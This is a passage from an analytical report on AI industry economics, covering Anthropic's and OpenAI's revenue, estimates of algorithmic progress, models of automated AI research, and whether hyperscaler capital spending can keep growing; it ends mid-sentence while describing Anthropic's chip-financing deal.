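The two columns aren't fully comparable. Anthropic includes sales through cloud companies in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales, as *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) explains.

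Run rates can also exaggerate a good month. Anthropic multiplies customers' usage fees from the past 28 days by 13, then adds a month's subscription fees multiplied by 12, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026). The result rose 14% in October alone. Reports from unnamed sources add uncertainty. One put OpenAI's run rate at $70 billion, but OpenAI told investors it had ended September at roughly $50 billion, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*.

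Quarterly revenue is a steadier measure. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times as much as a year earlier. OpenAI's was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Growing 47% every quarter would still multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year, but Anthropic warns in its filing that run-rate growth will slow, perhaps sharply.

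The companies also differ in how much of their costs revenue covers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reports that Anthropic earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on compute in the third quarter. After its other costs, it had an operating loss of $567 million under standard accounting rules. OpenAI, by its own adjusted measure, lost about $1.09 for every dollar of revenue. So far, Anthropic's sales can therefore pay for most of its growth in compute, while OpenAI relies much more on investors who expect higher revenue later.

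### Revenue as a forecasting anchor

Revenue can also be evidence of how capable AI systems have become. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, bases its forecasts partly on revenue, along with how much AI speeds up coding at the companies that develop it. Its rule of thumb is that revenue rises about tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured, revenue would grow 8.6x a year.

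In the year to summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined run rate rose about sixfold, from $17 billion to at least $105 billion. If the index gained 14 points in that time, revenue rose tenfold for every 18 points, which is fairly close to the rule. But Anthropic's revenue grew at a rate of tenfold for every 12 points and OpenAI's at tenfold for every 29, so a forecaster who used only one company could get very different dates depending on which they chose.

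The past relationship between capability and revenue may also be a poor guide to how much capability alone earns. Revenue started near zero, and some of its growth came from customers just discovering the products. Competition can also weaken the link. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog argued that capability could keep rising while revenue fell, if several labs had similar models. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell rapidly, so a lab that stopped improving would soon have to charge much less for the same work.

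Another commenter distrusted revenue as an anchor because much of 2026's AI revenue came from companies' trial projects and from compute deals that the sellers financed. The concern about financing applies more to cloud companies than to labs. Amazon and Alphabet have invested in Anthropic, which spends some of the money on their data centres. Ehsan notes that this makes it hard to tell how much of the cloud demand would exist without the investment. This funding inflates cloud revenue but doesn't directly create customers for Anthropic. The number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 rose from just over 950 to more than 11,900 in a year. Some may still be running trials, but growth this broad is hard to attribute to a few financing deals.

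### How soon revenue would meet the limits of the world economy

A ceiling still exists if revenue funds investment, although it's much higher than the ones Carey and Cotra used. Customers can't spend more on AI than the world economy produces, and most of them will pay only if AI saves them labour or helps them produce more. The two companies' latest run rates add up to about $131 billion. The table shows how long they would take to reach two much larger sums:

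| Growth of combined revenue per year | Years to reach $10 trillion | Years to reach $50 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 6.3 | 8.6 |
| 3x | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| 8.6x, from the AI Futures Project's rule | 2.0 | 2.8 |

Ten trillion dollars is roughly 9% of world output, which is about $117 trillion a year, and $50 trillion is everything the world's workers earn in a year. If it grew 3x a year, the two companies' annual revenue would reach $10 trillion before the end of 2030 and $50 trillion in 2032. At 8.6x a year, it would reach $50 trillion in less than three years, so the rule that revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points can't hold for long unless AI transforms the economy at the same time.

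A larger economy would raise the ceiling, but probably not enough to keep revenue tripling. If world output grew 20% a year, as it can in GATE after AI automates 30% of tasks, it would double in under four years. That doubling would let revenue keep tripling annually for only about eight more months. After that, revenue could grow only as fast as the economy. Even growth of 30% a year, Potlogea and Ho's threshold for "explosive" growth, would be far below the 3.5x a year at which training costs have been rising.

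Still, the loop could fund much more compute before then. If revenue tripled every year for four years, it would grow 81-fold. If labs spent a constant share of it on compute and price-performance improved at 1.49x a year, they could then buy about 400 times as much compute as now, assuming chip makers could supply it. So if revenue keeps tripling, a forecaster who expects spending growth to end in 2027 or 2028 could miss most of the increase.

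### What happens if revenue disappoints

Investors could also lose confidence long before revenue approaches these limits. The International AI Safety Report, a review of AI research chaired by Yoshua Bengio, warns that investment could fall if returns are weak. Because companies commit money years ahead, a slowdown in revenue growth alone could cause them to cut their plans.

Until the autumn of 2026, revenue mostly beat expectations. The Information had reported an optimistic projection that OpenAI and Anthropic would earn a combined $85 billion in 2027, but their revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was already equivalent to $108 billion a year. Anthropic had told investors that its run rate would pass $50 billion by the end of July, and it exceeded $65 billion. Early in the year, Epoch AI projected that Anthropic's revenue could overtake OpenAI's by mid-2026 if recent growth continued.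 Epoch AI called this an aggressive way to forecast revenue, because both companies reportedly expected slower growth, but by the summer Anthropic's reported run rate was higher than OpenAI's.

OpenAI's more recent results are less encouraging. Its run rate was still $50 billion at the end of November, about 20% below its internal target, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. Much of the shortfall was reportedly due to weak demand for GPT-6.2, its latest model. Shares in the memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix fell more than 6% as investors worried that slower growth at the labs would reduce demand for hardware. OpenAI had also cut its funding round from at least $30 billion to $20 billion.

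One disappointing model therefore affected both revenue and investors' expectations, and in this way the loop could also make a slowdown worse. But a fall in share prices doesn't immediately cut budgets. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* notes that OpenAI reports more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, and that even a long slowdown at OpenAI wouldn't necessarily mean that demand for chips was collapsing. Anthropic's run rate also rose by $10 billion in October, so it may have gained some of the growth that OpenAI lost.

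Anthropic doesn't expect its revenue to keep tripling either. Its target for 2028 is $190 billion to $200 billion. If it earns about $20 billion in the last quarter of 2026, its revenue for that year will be around $53 billion, and it would need to grow 1.9x a year to reach the target. If its spending on compute grew at the same rate and price-performance improved 1.49x a year, its compute would grow 2.8x a year. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, a time horizon that had doubled every seven months would then double about every 11. Progress could therefore slow noticeably even if Anthropic met its revenue target.

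## The view that better software can replace growth in spending

Anthropic's revenue target implies that growth in its compute will slow. Some forecasters still expect AI progress to continue at its present pace or speed up, because companies keep finding better software. "Software" here includes algorithms, training data and training techniques.

Training costs have been growing 3.5x a year, so if budgets stopped growing, the annual gain from software would have to be 3.5 times as large to keep up the same pace of progress. If algorithmic progress is now 3x a year, it would have to reach 10.5x, which is slightly more than twice the present rate on a logarithmic scale. If it is already 10x, it would have to reach 35x, about 1.5 times the present rate on the same scale. The speedup required therefore depends on how fast software improves today, and estimates of that differ widely.

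### How fast software has been improving

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho surveys estimates of algorithmic progress and gives a simple example of it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Comparing OpenAI's models in this way suggests progress of 2x to 5x a year.

The standard estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, which covered only the pre-training of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.8x a year, which most writers round to 3x. In December 2025, Epoch AI researchers made a new estimate that also included some gains from later stages of training. Their main method gave 6x a year, but the rate ranged from 2x to 50x across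 model families, and a second statistical method gave 20x.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports a much higher rate, 16x to 60x per year. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. Its researcher selected models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached a given level of capability with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The resulting rate measures how quickly developers can catch up with a capability that already exists.

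Few models qualify for such a line, so one pair can distort it. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that rate held for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million. MIRI's researcher prefers the median across capability levels, which such outliers barely affect. The researcher expects the result to be too low because the data leave out proprietary models whose compute nobody can estimate well.

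At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates progress at about 1.6x a year if data and model size stay fixed. Ho's own guess for all of training is 10x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x.

The last column of the table shows how much of the present growth in effective compute would remain if spending stopped growing but price-performance kept improving 1.49x a year and software kept improving at its present rate.

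| Estimate | What it measures | Progress per year | Share of present pace left on a flat budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training efficiency at fixed data and model size | 1.6x | 41% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training compute for a given performance | 3x | 54% |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | Mostly pre-training compute for a given capability | 6x | 64% |
| Epoch AI, Ho's guess | All training compute for a given capability | 10x | 68% |
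| MIRI | Least compute needed to match an existing capability | 16x to 60x | 72% to 78% |

Even on the highest estimate, progress slows by about a fifth. Software can fully replace growth in spending only if it improves faster than it does now.

### Catching up is cheaper than moving ahead

The highest rates also reflect gains a frontier lab can't rely on, because developers often match an existing model with less compute through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and needed about 3% of the training compute, but someone had to train the larger model first. Distillation lets a company on a flat budget sell last year's capability for less, but, as Epoch AI notes, it doesn't let the company surpass its largest existing models.

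*The Price of Progress* found a similar contrast in the cost of using models. The price of a given level of benchmark performance fell 5x to 10x a year, but running the benchmarks on the newest models became more expensive. Part of the fall came from cheaper chips and competition between sellers. According to a passage quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the paper tried to remove both effects by looking only at open models and dividing out the fall in hardware prices, which left about 3x a year for algorithms. That matches the standard estimate for training, but a lab could make its models 3x cheaper to run each year without getting any better at training new ones.

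### Whether better algorithms need more compute

All these rates come from years when compute was growing fast, and they might not hold without that growth. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* lists three ways algorithms could improve. Researchers may have theoretical insights they can use immediately. They may adopt methods that only work on large systems, once they have such systems. Or they may find better methods by testing many candidates, which takes compute. Only theoretical insight would be unaffected by a flat budget.

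In chess programs and several other areas of computing, better algorithms have contributed about as much to progress as better hardware. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that hardware also drove much of the progress in algorithms, because the similar contributions would be a strange coincidence if algorithms depended only on insight.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found direct evidence that gains depend on scale. The standard estimate implies that algorithms made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed the main innovations from small models to measure how much each had helped, they could explain less than 10x of that gain. Innovations they didn't test explained less than another 10x.

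They then compared a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called an LSTM at several scales. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10¹⁶. If that trend continues to 10²³ FLOP, the gain is more than 20,000x. Most of it comes from two changes, the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. Developers had made both changes by 2022 but kept gaining from them as they used more compute. Much of the progress that seems to come from a steady flow of new ideas may therefore be the delayed benefit of these two changes, and that benefit would stop growing if training runs stopped growing.

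The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but the conclusion is about training runs 100,000 times larger. The experiments also didn't test improvements in data, which may explain much of the recent progress and may depend less on scale. But OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on better data, and a company with a flat budget would have to take that money from something else.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

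capability = min(A, T) × T

*A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing until compute catches up. But Cunningham and colleagues also point out that labs may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they planned to scale up. If compute stopped growing, labs would have more reason to look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as academic researchers already do.

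### Letting AI do the research

Software could start improving faster on a flat budget if AI systems took over the work of finding better software. To model this, we can use the version of the research equation in which Whitfill and colleagues add labour, *L*, to experimental compute:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ

*A* is again the level of the algorithms, *E* the compute for experiments, and β how quickly new improvements get harder to find. The new parameter α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of labour relative to experiments. λ now applies to both inputs together and is below 1 if extra researchers partly repeat each other's work.

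Suppose that AI does all the research and that compute is fixed. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*. Substituting *A* for *L* and dividing both sides by *A* gives

growth of A ∝ A^(αλ − β)

Each doubling of *A* provides twice as much labour, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^(αλ). It also makes the next improvement harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Progress therefore accelerates if αλ is larger than β, and slows if αλ is smaller, with each doubling taking longer than the last. If a constant number of humans do the research, labour does not grow as algorithms improve, so progress slows for any β above zero.

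For OpenAI, Whitfill and colleagues use outside estimates of 0.67 for α and 0.95 for λ/β. Their product is 0.64, but acceleration requires a product above 1. However, researchers estimate λ/β by comparing the rate of algorithmic progress with the growth of research inputs. Epoch AI notes that existing estimates assume algorithmic progress of 3x a year. If the true rate is 10x, λ/β roughly doubles, the product rises to about 1.3, and the equation predicts acceleration.

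The next table shows the rate of algorithmic progress as a percentage of its rate when compute stops growing. It assumes that λ is 1 and that the AI researchers initially do as much work as the people they replace.

| Time on fixed compute | Human researchers, starting at 3x a year | AI researchers, starting at 3x a year | AI researchers, starting at 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 46% | 70% | 163% |
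| 2 years | 30% | 54% | 440% |

In the last column, growth becomes infinite after about two years and seven months, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. Still, past progress is uncertain enough that the equation can give either a fading trend or an explosive one.

### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

In that equation, enough labour can make up for any shortage of experiments. Many researchers doubt this. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small tests and then fail at large scale. If so, the large tests are still necessary, however many AI researchers are available. OpenAI's spending fits this view. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest went to experiments.

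Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a "constant elasticity of substitution" function. With equal weights on compute and labour, it is

research input = (½E^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ is zero or above, more labour can raise the research input without limit. If ρ is negative, research needs both inputs. As labour grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero, and the research input levels off at 2^(−1/ρ) times its original value. That ceiling is 32 times the original value for a ρ of −0.2, 4 times for −0.5 and 2 times for −1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* similarly calculates that with a ρ of −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold.

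A 30-fold speed-up would be dramatic but brief. If algorithms had been improving 3x a year, β were about 1, and labour became unlimited overnight, developers would make almost three years of ordinary progress in ten months. By then, improvements would be so much harder to find that progress would be back at its old pace and still slowing.

Nobody has reliably estimated ρ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to do so using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. A lab could learn more by randomly varying how much labour and compute each team gets, but this would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more they could achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

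Adding researchers could also stop helping for reasons unrelated to compute. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two teams making the same discovery are worth little more than one. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of others, so there is a limit to how many researchers can do useful work at once. If better tools raise this limit as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the acceleration condition above still holds. If the limit rises more slowly, the acceleration takes longer, and if it rises slowly enough, automation speeds up growth without ever making it explosive.

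Copies of one AI model should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share all their notes. But they also tend to make the same mistakes, which makes them more likely to duplicate work. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert predicts that repetition and friction will increase as labs add agents and compute, and that progress will look more linear than exponential.

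### A project with a tenth of the compute

Another way to judge how well software replaces compute is to compare a project that loses 90% of its compute with one whose compute stays fixed at the original level. If the first project cut compute for experiments, AI researchers and final training runs in the same proportion, it would have a tenth as much for training, so it would need better software to reach the same capability. It would also have fewer resources for finding that software, and the search would get harder as the software improved.

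If research effort falls by a factor *r*, the project eventually progresses *N* times more slowly, where

N = (r × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

For example, if research effort falls 3.6-fold and β is 1, progress is six times slower. If β is close to zero, meaning that ideas hardly get harder to find, the slowdown is *r*. If ideas get harder to find very quickly, the slowdown approaches tenfold. In 2026 simulations with a modified version of the AI Futures Project's model, the slowdown was about sixfold, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. It was about fivefold when the cut came two years before AI could automate coding.

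In this model, software makes up for only a small part of the lost compute. The true slowdown could be greater, because the model treats AI development as a single training run that never has to restart. A smaller project would take much longer to retrain an AI system from scratch. But a flat budget is a much milder constraint than a 90% cut, and a project that keeps its existing chips doesn't lose that compute.

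Compute might not stay fixed if AI took over software research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a case where AI also helps with research in other sectors and higher economic output pays for more research. In the simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors makes growth explosive within six years. Part of the acceleration comes from the extra money, so this wouldn't be progress on a flat budget.

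### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI already helps AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more human labour or compute. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which past data suggest that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points. If doubling research effort doubles algorithmic efficiency, those 4.5 points have to at least double research effort for the process to sustain itself. Each point therefore has to increase research effort by about 15%.

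The actual increase seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that gain is 9% per point, so 4.5 points raise research effort about 1.5-fold instead of doubling it. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining but appears to be getting stronger.

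Their 15% threshold again assumes algorithmic progress of 3x a year. At 10x, with the same growth in research inputs, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the reported gain of 9%. But 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think Anthropic's staff overestimated their gains, and labour is only part of research. If labour has a weight of two-thirds, quadrupling it raises research effort 2.5-fold, or about 6% per point. This is so close to 7% that small errors could change whether the gain exceeds the threshold. Two of the paper's authors write in a note for METR (2026) that the calculation is very loose and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

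Cunningham and colleagues collect several other measurements that the labs have published. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than Anthropic's human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. Both are Anthropic's own figures, and lines of code are a poor measure of research. Technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of only 1.4x to 2x. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports a measure meant to account for the difficulty of the work. Contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

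According to an OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026), the median OpenAI researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August, which would be $150,000 over 250 working days. Willison, a software developer, guesses that the jump since July came from early access to GPT-6 Astra. The chart doesn't show what OpenAI gets in return for this spending. The rise also means that AI research labour has been growing partly because budgets have, so its recent growth is weak evidence of what would happen if budgets were frozen.

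The recent acceleration at Anthropic needs similar caution. Even if METR is right that AI assistance caused most of it, Anthropic's compute was growing quickly at the same time, and extra research labour can double the pace once without making progress self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the general point that progress can be fast without being self-amplifying, and can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concludes that the existing evidence isn't good enough to forecast how automated AI research will develop.

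METR researchers directly measured whether AI agents keep finding improvements as more money is spent on them. They had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and its returns fell much more slowly. The agents' result comes from a single run, but it fits the idea that AI quickly uses up the easy improvements. If the same happened across AI research, the remaining work would soon limit overall progress. For instance, if two parts of training each use half the compute and AI removes almost all the compute needed for one of them, the total falls only by about half.

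## How much longer spending can grow at its present rate

Software would have to improve much faster than it does now to replace growth in spending, so the pace of AI progress depends heavily on how long companies can keep raising their budgets. Labs and data-centre owners face different limits. Labs mostly rent their computing power, so they can grow faster than the industry as long as they can take over chips from other customers, but the owners have to pay for every new chip.

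### What the labs and the hyperscalers spend now

Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x a year at OpenAI. Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing supports the first figure. Its compute bill rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, or 3.8x, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Less than a third of that half-year's bill went to serving customers, and most of the rest went to training and research. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

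Anthropic has already contracted for much of its growth over the next year. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, about $70 billion of its commitments, nearly all for computing, falls due within 12 months. If its spending kept quadrupling each year from the third quarter's $10 billion, it would spend about $100 billion over the next four quarters, and these commitments would cover roughly two-thirds of that. Anthropic also had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it is unlikely to run out of money in the next year, but it could run short of computing capacity. When demand exceeded what it had booked, it bought $5 billion of short-term computing at prices well above those in its long-term contracts.

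The hyperscalers spend much more, but their spending grows more slowly. The table uses figures from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The last four rows are analysts' average forecasts, and the 2026 figure has to include an estimate for the end of the year.

| Year | Hyperscaler capex ($ billion) | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 159 | 1.2x |
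| 2023 | 154 | 0.97x |
| 2024 | 241 | 1.6x |
| 2025 | 416 | 1.7x |
| 2026 | 777 | 1.9x |
| 2027 | about 1,100 | 1.4x |
| 2028 | about 1,200 | 1.1x |
| 2029 | about 1,100 | 0.9x |
| 2030 | about 1,200 | 1.1x |

Spending grew faster in 2026 than the 1.7x trend, with little sign of a slowdown in the third quarter. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $207 billion that quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total at more than $210 billion because it includes Amazon's finance leases, which are long-term rentals that accountants treat much like purchases.

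The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. That is slightly less than they expected in July, because Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion after other companies were late delivering capacity to it. None of them has given a figure for 2027, but Alphabet expects capex to "increase significantly" and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely for the four. Bank of America estimates $1.163 trillion for the hyperscalers, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

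These totals leave out some fast-growing spenders. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, planned to invest $88 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in its data centres in 2027, Finance.ua reports. Adding SpaceX to the hyperscalers raises the forecast growth for 2027 from 1.4x to 1.6x. Capex can also exclude data centres that a company leases. Meta, for instance, is paying only 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of two projects in Louisiana and Texas, which it will rent from 2028 and 2029.

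### How long the labs can outgrow the industry

Josh You of Epoch AI calls the AI compute that the frontier labs don't yet use "headroom". In the earlier example, Anthropic and OpenAI went from 20% of the world's compute to 80% in five years, because each year their compute quadrupled while the world's total tripled.

Five years may be too long. The computing power of newly sold chips has been growing about 2.5x a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and if that continues, growth in the total stock will also fall towards 2.5x. If the stock grew that slowly from the start, the two labs would reach 80% of it in about three years, near the end of 2028. Other labs want the same chips. The five labs with the most compute, which also include xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta, used somewhat less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, by You's estimate. If all five started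 from 45% and quadrupled their compute each year, they would need the entire stock before the end of 2027.

We can check this in dollars by extending the labs' spending at its present growth rates. For Anthropic's 2026 spending, we add about $10 billion for the third quarter and $14 billion for the fourth to the first-half bill.

| Year | Anthropic, 4x a year | OpenAI, 3x a year | Both labs | Forecast hyperscaler capex |
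|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $33 billion | $50 billion | $83 billion | $777 billion |
| 2027 | $132 billion | $150 billion | $282 billion | $1,100 billion |
| 2028 | $530 billion | $450 billion | $980 billion | $1,200 billion |
| 2029 | $2,110 billion | $1,350 billion | $3,460 billion | $1,100 billion |

Rent and capex aren't directly comparable, because an owner recovers the cost of a chip over several years of rent, which also has to cover electricity and profit. But the two labs can't pay three times as much in rent as the hyperscalers invest unless rents rise enormously. So either the labs' spending growth has to slow by about 2028, or the industry has to invest much more than analysts expect.

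OpenAI's plans imply such a slowdown. Its spending would have to grow only about 1.65x a year from $50 billion in 2026 to reach a cumulative total of $856 billion by 2030.

Once the labs use most of the world's compute, they can keep quadrupling it only if the industry's output of computing power quadruples too. The necessary growth in capex depends on price-performance:

growth in capex = growth in compute ÷ growth in price-performance

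If price-performance improves 1.49x a year, as Epoch AI currently estimates, capex would have to grow 2.7x a year. With the more cautious 1.3x that You uses, capex would have to grow 3.1x a year. The next table starts from capex of $1 trillion in 2027 and compares capex in 2030 with 2026 economic output, which is about $33 trillion for the United States and $117 trillion for the world.

| Capex growth per year | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Share of US GDP in 2030 | Share of world output in 2030 |
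|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7x | $1.7 trillion | $2.9 trillion | $4.9 trillion | 15% | 4% |
| 2.7x | $2.7 trillion | $7.3 trillion | $19.7 trillion | 60% | 17% |
| 3.1x | $3.1 trillion | $9.6 trillion | $29.8 trillion | 90% | 25% |

If output grew 5% a year in dollar terms, the shares would be a little less than a fifth smaller. The world invests roughly a quarter of its output, counting everything from houses to power stations. Spending that grew 2.7x a year would take up about two-thirds of that investment by 2030, and spending that grew 3.1x a year would take up all of it. You concludes that the labs could keep quadrupling their compute after the headroom is gone only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

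If the industry stayed on its 1.7x trend instead, growth in the labs' compute would fall from 4x a year to about 2.5x, a third slower on a logarithmic scale.

### Whether the hyperscalers can pay for 1.7x

The 1.7x trend would also be hard to sustain, because the companies' income is growing more slowly. Epoch AI compared the capex of the five hyperscalers with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before any investment. From the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, capex grew about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. Epoch AI extended both trends and found that capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

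Third-quarter results suggest that the combined capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft did overtake their operating cash flow. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex. Finance.ua puts it at minus $33.5 billion for Amazon, minus $9.1 billion for Alphabet, minus $2.1 billion for Meta and plus $18.6 billion for Microsoft, a combined shortfall of about $26 billion. Oracle isn't in that total, but according to Epoch AI's trend lines, its capex had already overtaken its operating cash flow.

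Alphabet and Meta crossed earlier than Epoch AI's extrapolation, which put Alphabet's crossing in early 2027 and Meta's in the third quarter of 2027. Alphabet's free cash flow was already negative in the second quarter of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026).

One quarter can exaggerate the strain, though. Alphabet also paid a European Commission fine and bought inventory for chip systems that it sells to customers. Amazon collects much of its cash in the fourth quarter, and Epoch AI found that adjusting for this seasonal pattern would delay the crossover by about a quarter. Over the first nine months of 2026, the four companies generated $498 billion in cash and invested almost all of it, $496.7 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). In the same months of 2025, they had $144 billion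 left over.

These companies can have negative free cash flow and still report profits, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. Alphabet generally puts that at six years for servers and networking equipment, so most of the cost of this year's purchases hasn't yet reduced profits. But they now have to pay for further growth in capex by using their savings, cutting other spending, borrowing or selling shares.

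They have started doing all of these. Alphabet and Meta bought back no shares in the first nine months of 2026, after spending more than $66 billion on buybacks in the same period of 2025, but they can make that saving only once. In the third quarter, Alphabet issued $28.7 billion of debt and raised $12.4 billion by selling shares. The five hyperscalers sold $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in nine months, LaC News24 reports, and Goldman Sachs expects their debt to grow by another $400 billion in 2027.

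Bank of America's forecast provides a way to estimate how much outside money the 1.7x trend would need. It expects hyperscalers to have negative free cash flow of about $163 billion in 2027, so with capex of $1,163 billion, their operating cash flow would be about $1 trillion. If both then follow Epoch AI's trends, the gap grows quickly:

| Year | Capex, growing 1.7x | Operating cash flow, growing 1.23x | Gap to fill |
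|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.16 trillion | $1.00 trillion | $0.16 trillion |
| 2028 | $1.98 trillion | $1.23 trillion | $0.75 trillion |
| 2029 | $3.36 trillion | $1.51 trillion | $1.85 trillion |
| 2030 | $5.71 trillion | $1.86 trillion | $3.85 trillion |

Lenders and shareholders could probably cover the gap in 2027 and perhaps in 2028, although the 2028 gap is nearly twice the increase in debt that Goldman Sachs expects in 2027. In 2030, a handful of companies would have to raise more than 3% of the world's output. If outside funding never rose above $400 billion a year, capex would still grow 1.4x in 2028, but only about 1.2x a year after that. With price-performance improving 1.49x a year, growth in new computing power would fall from 2.5x a year to about 1.75x.

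The weakest assumption in this table is that operating cash flow keeps growing at 23%. Hyperscalers invest in data centres because they expect the income from them to rise, and some of it is rising fast. Google Cloud's operating income tripled in a year to $11.1 billion. But the four companies' combined operating cash flow grew 24% in the first nine months of 2026, about the same as the earlier trend, while capex grew 93%. Cash flow could still start growing faster, because new data centres take time to earn anything.

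Investors have become less patient. The four companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after their third-quarter results, and Alphabet's shares fell about 13%. The share price of Microsoft, the only one with positive free cash flow, changed little. Alphabet's profit also missed expectations and its search business grew more slowly, so cash flow wasn't the only reason for the falls. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts, "We can fund this plan."

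### How Anthropic borrowed $34.5 billion for chips

A young company like Anthropic can't borrow as cheaply as Alphabet. It gets around this by having its suppliers guarantee the debt, an arrangement Epoch AI examines in detail. In the largest example, a June 2026 deal for more than a gigawatt of TPUs (Google's AI chips), investors committed $34.5 billion in debt.

The borrower is a company called AI XPV Platform, which exists only for this purpose. Atlas SP Partners, part of the investment firm Apollo, owns it and put in $800 million, according to Dong, in *标杆“芯片融资”交易*. The deal works as follows:

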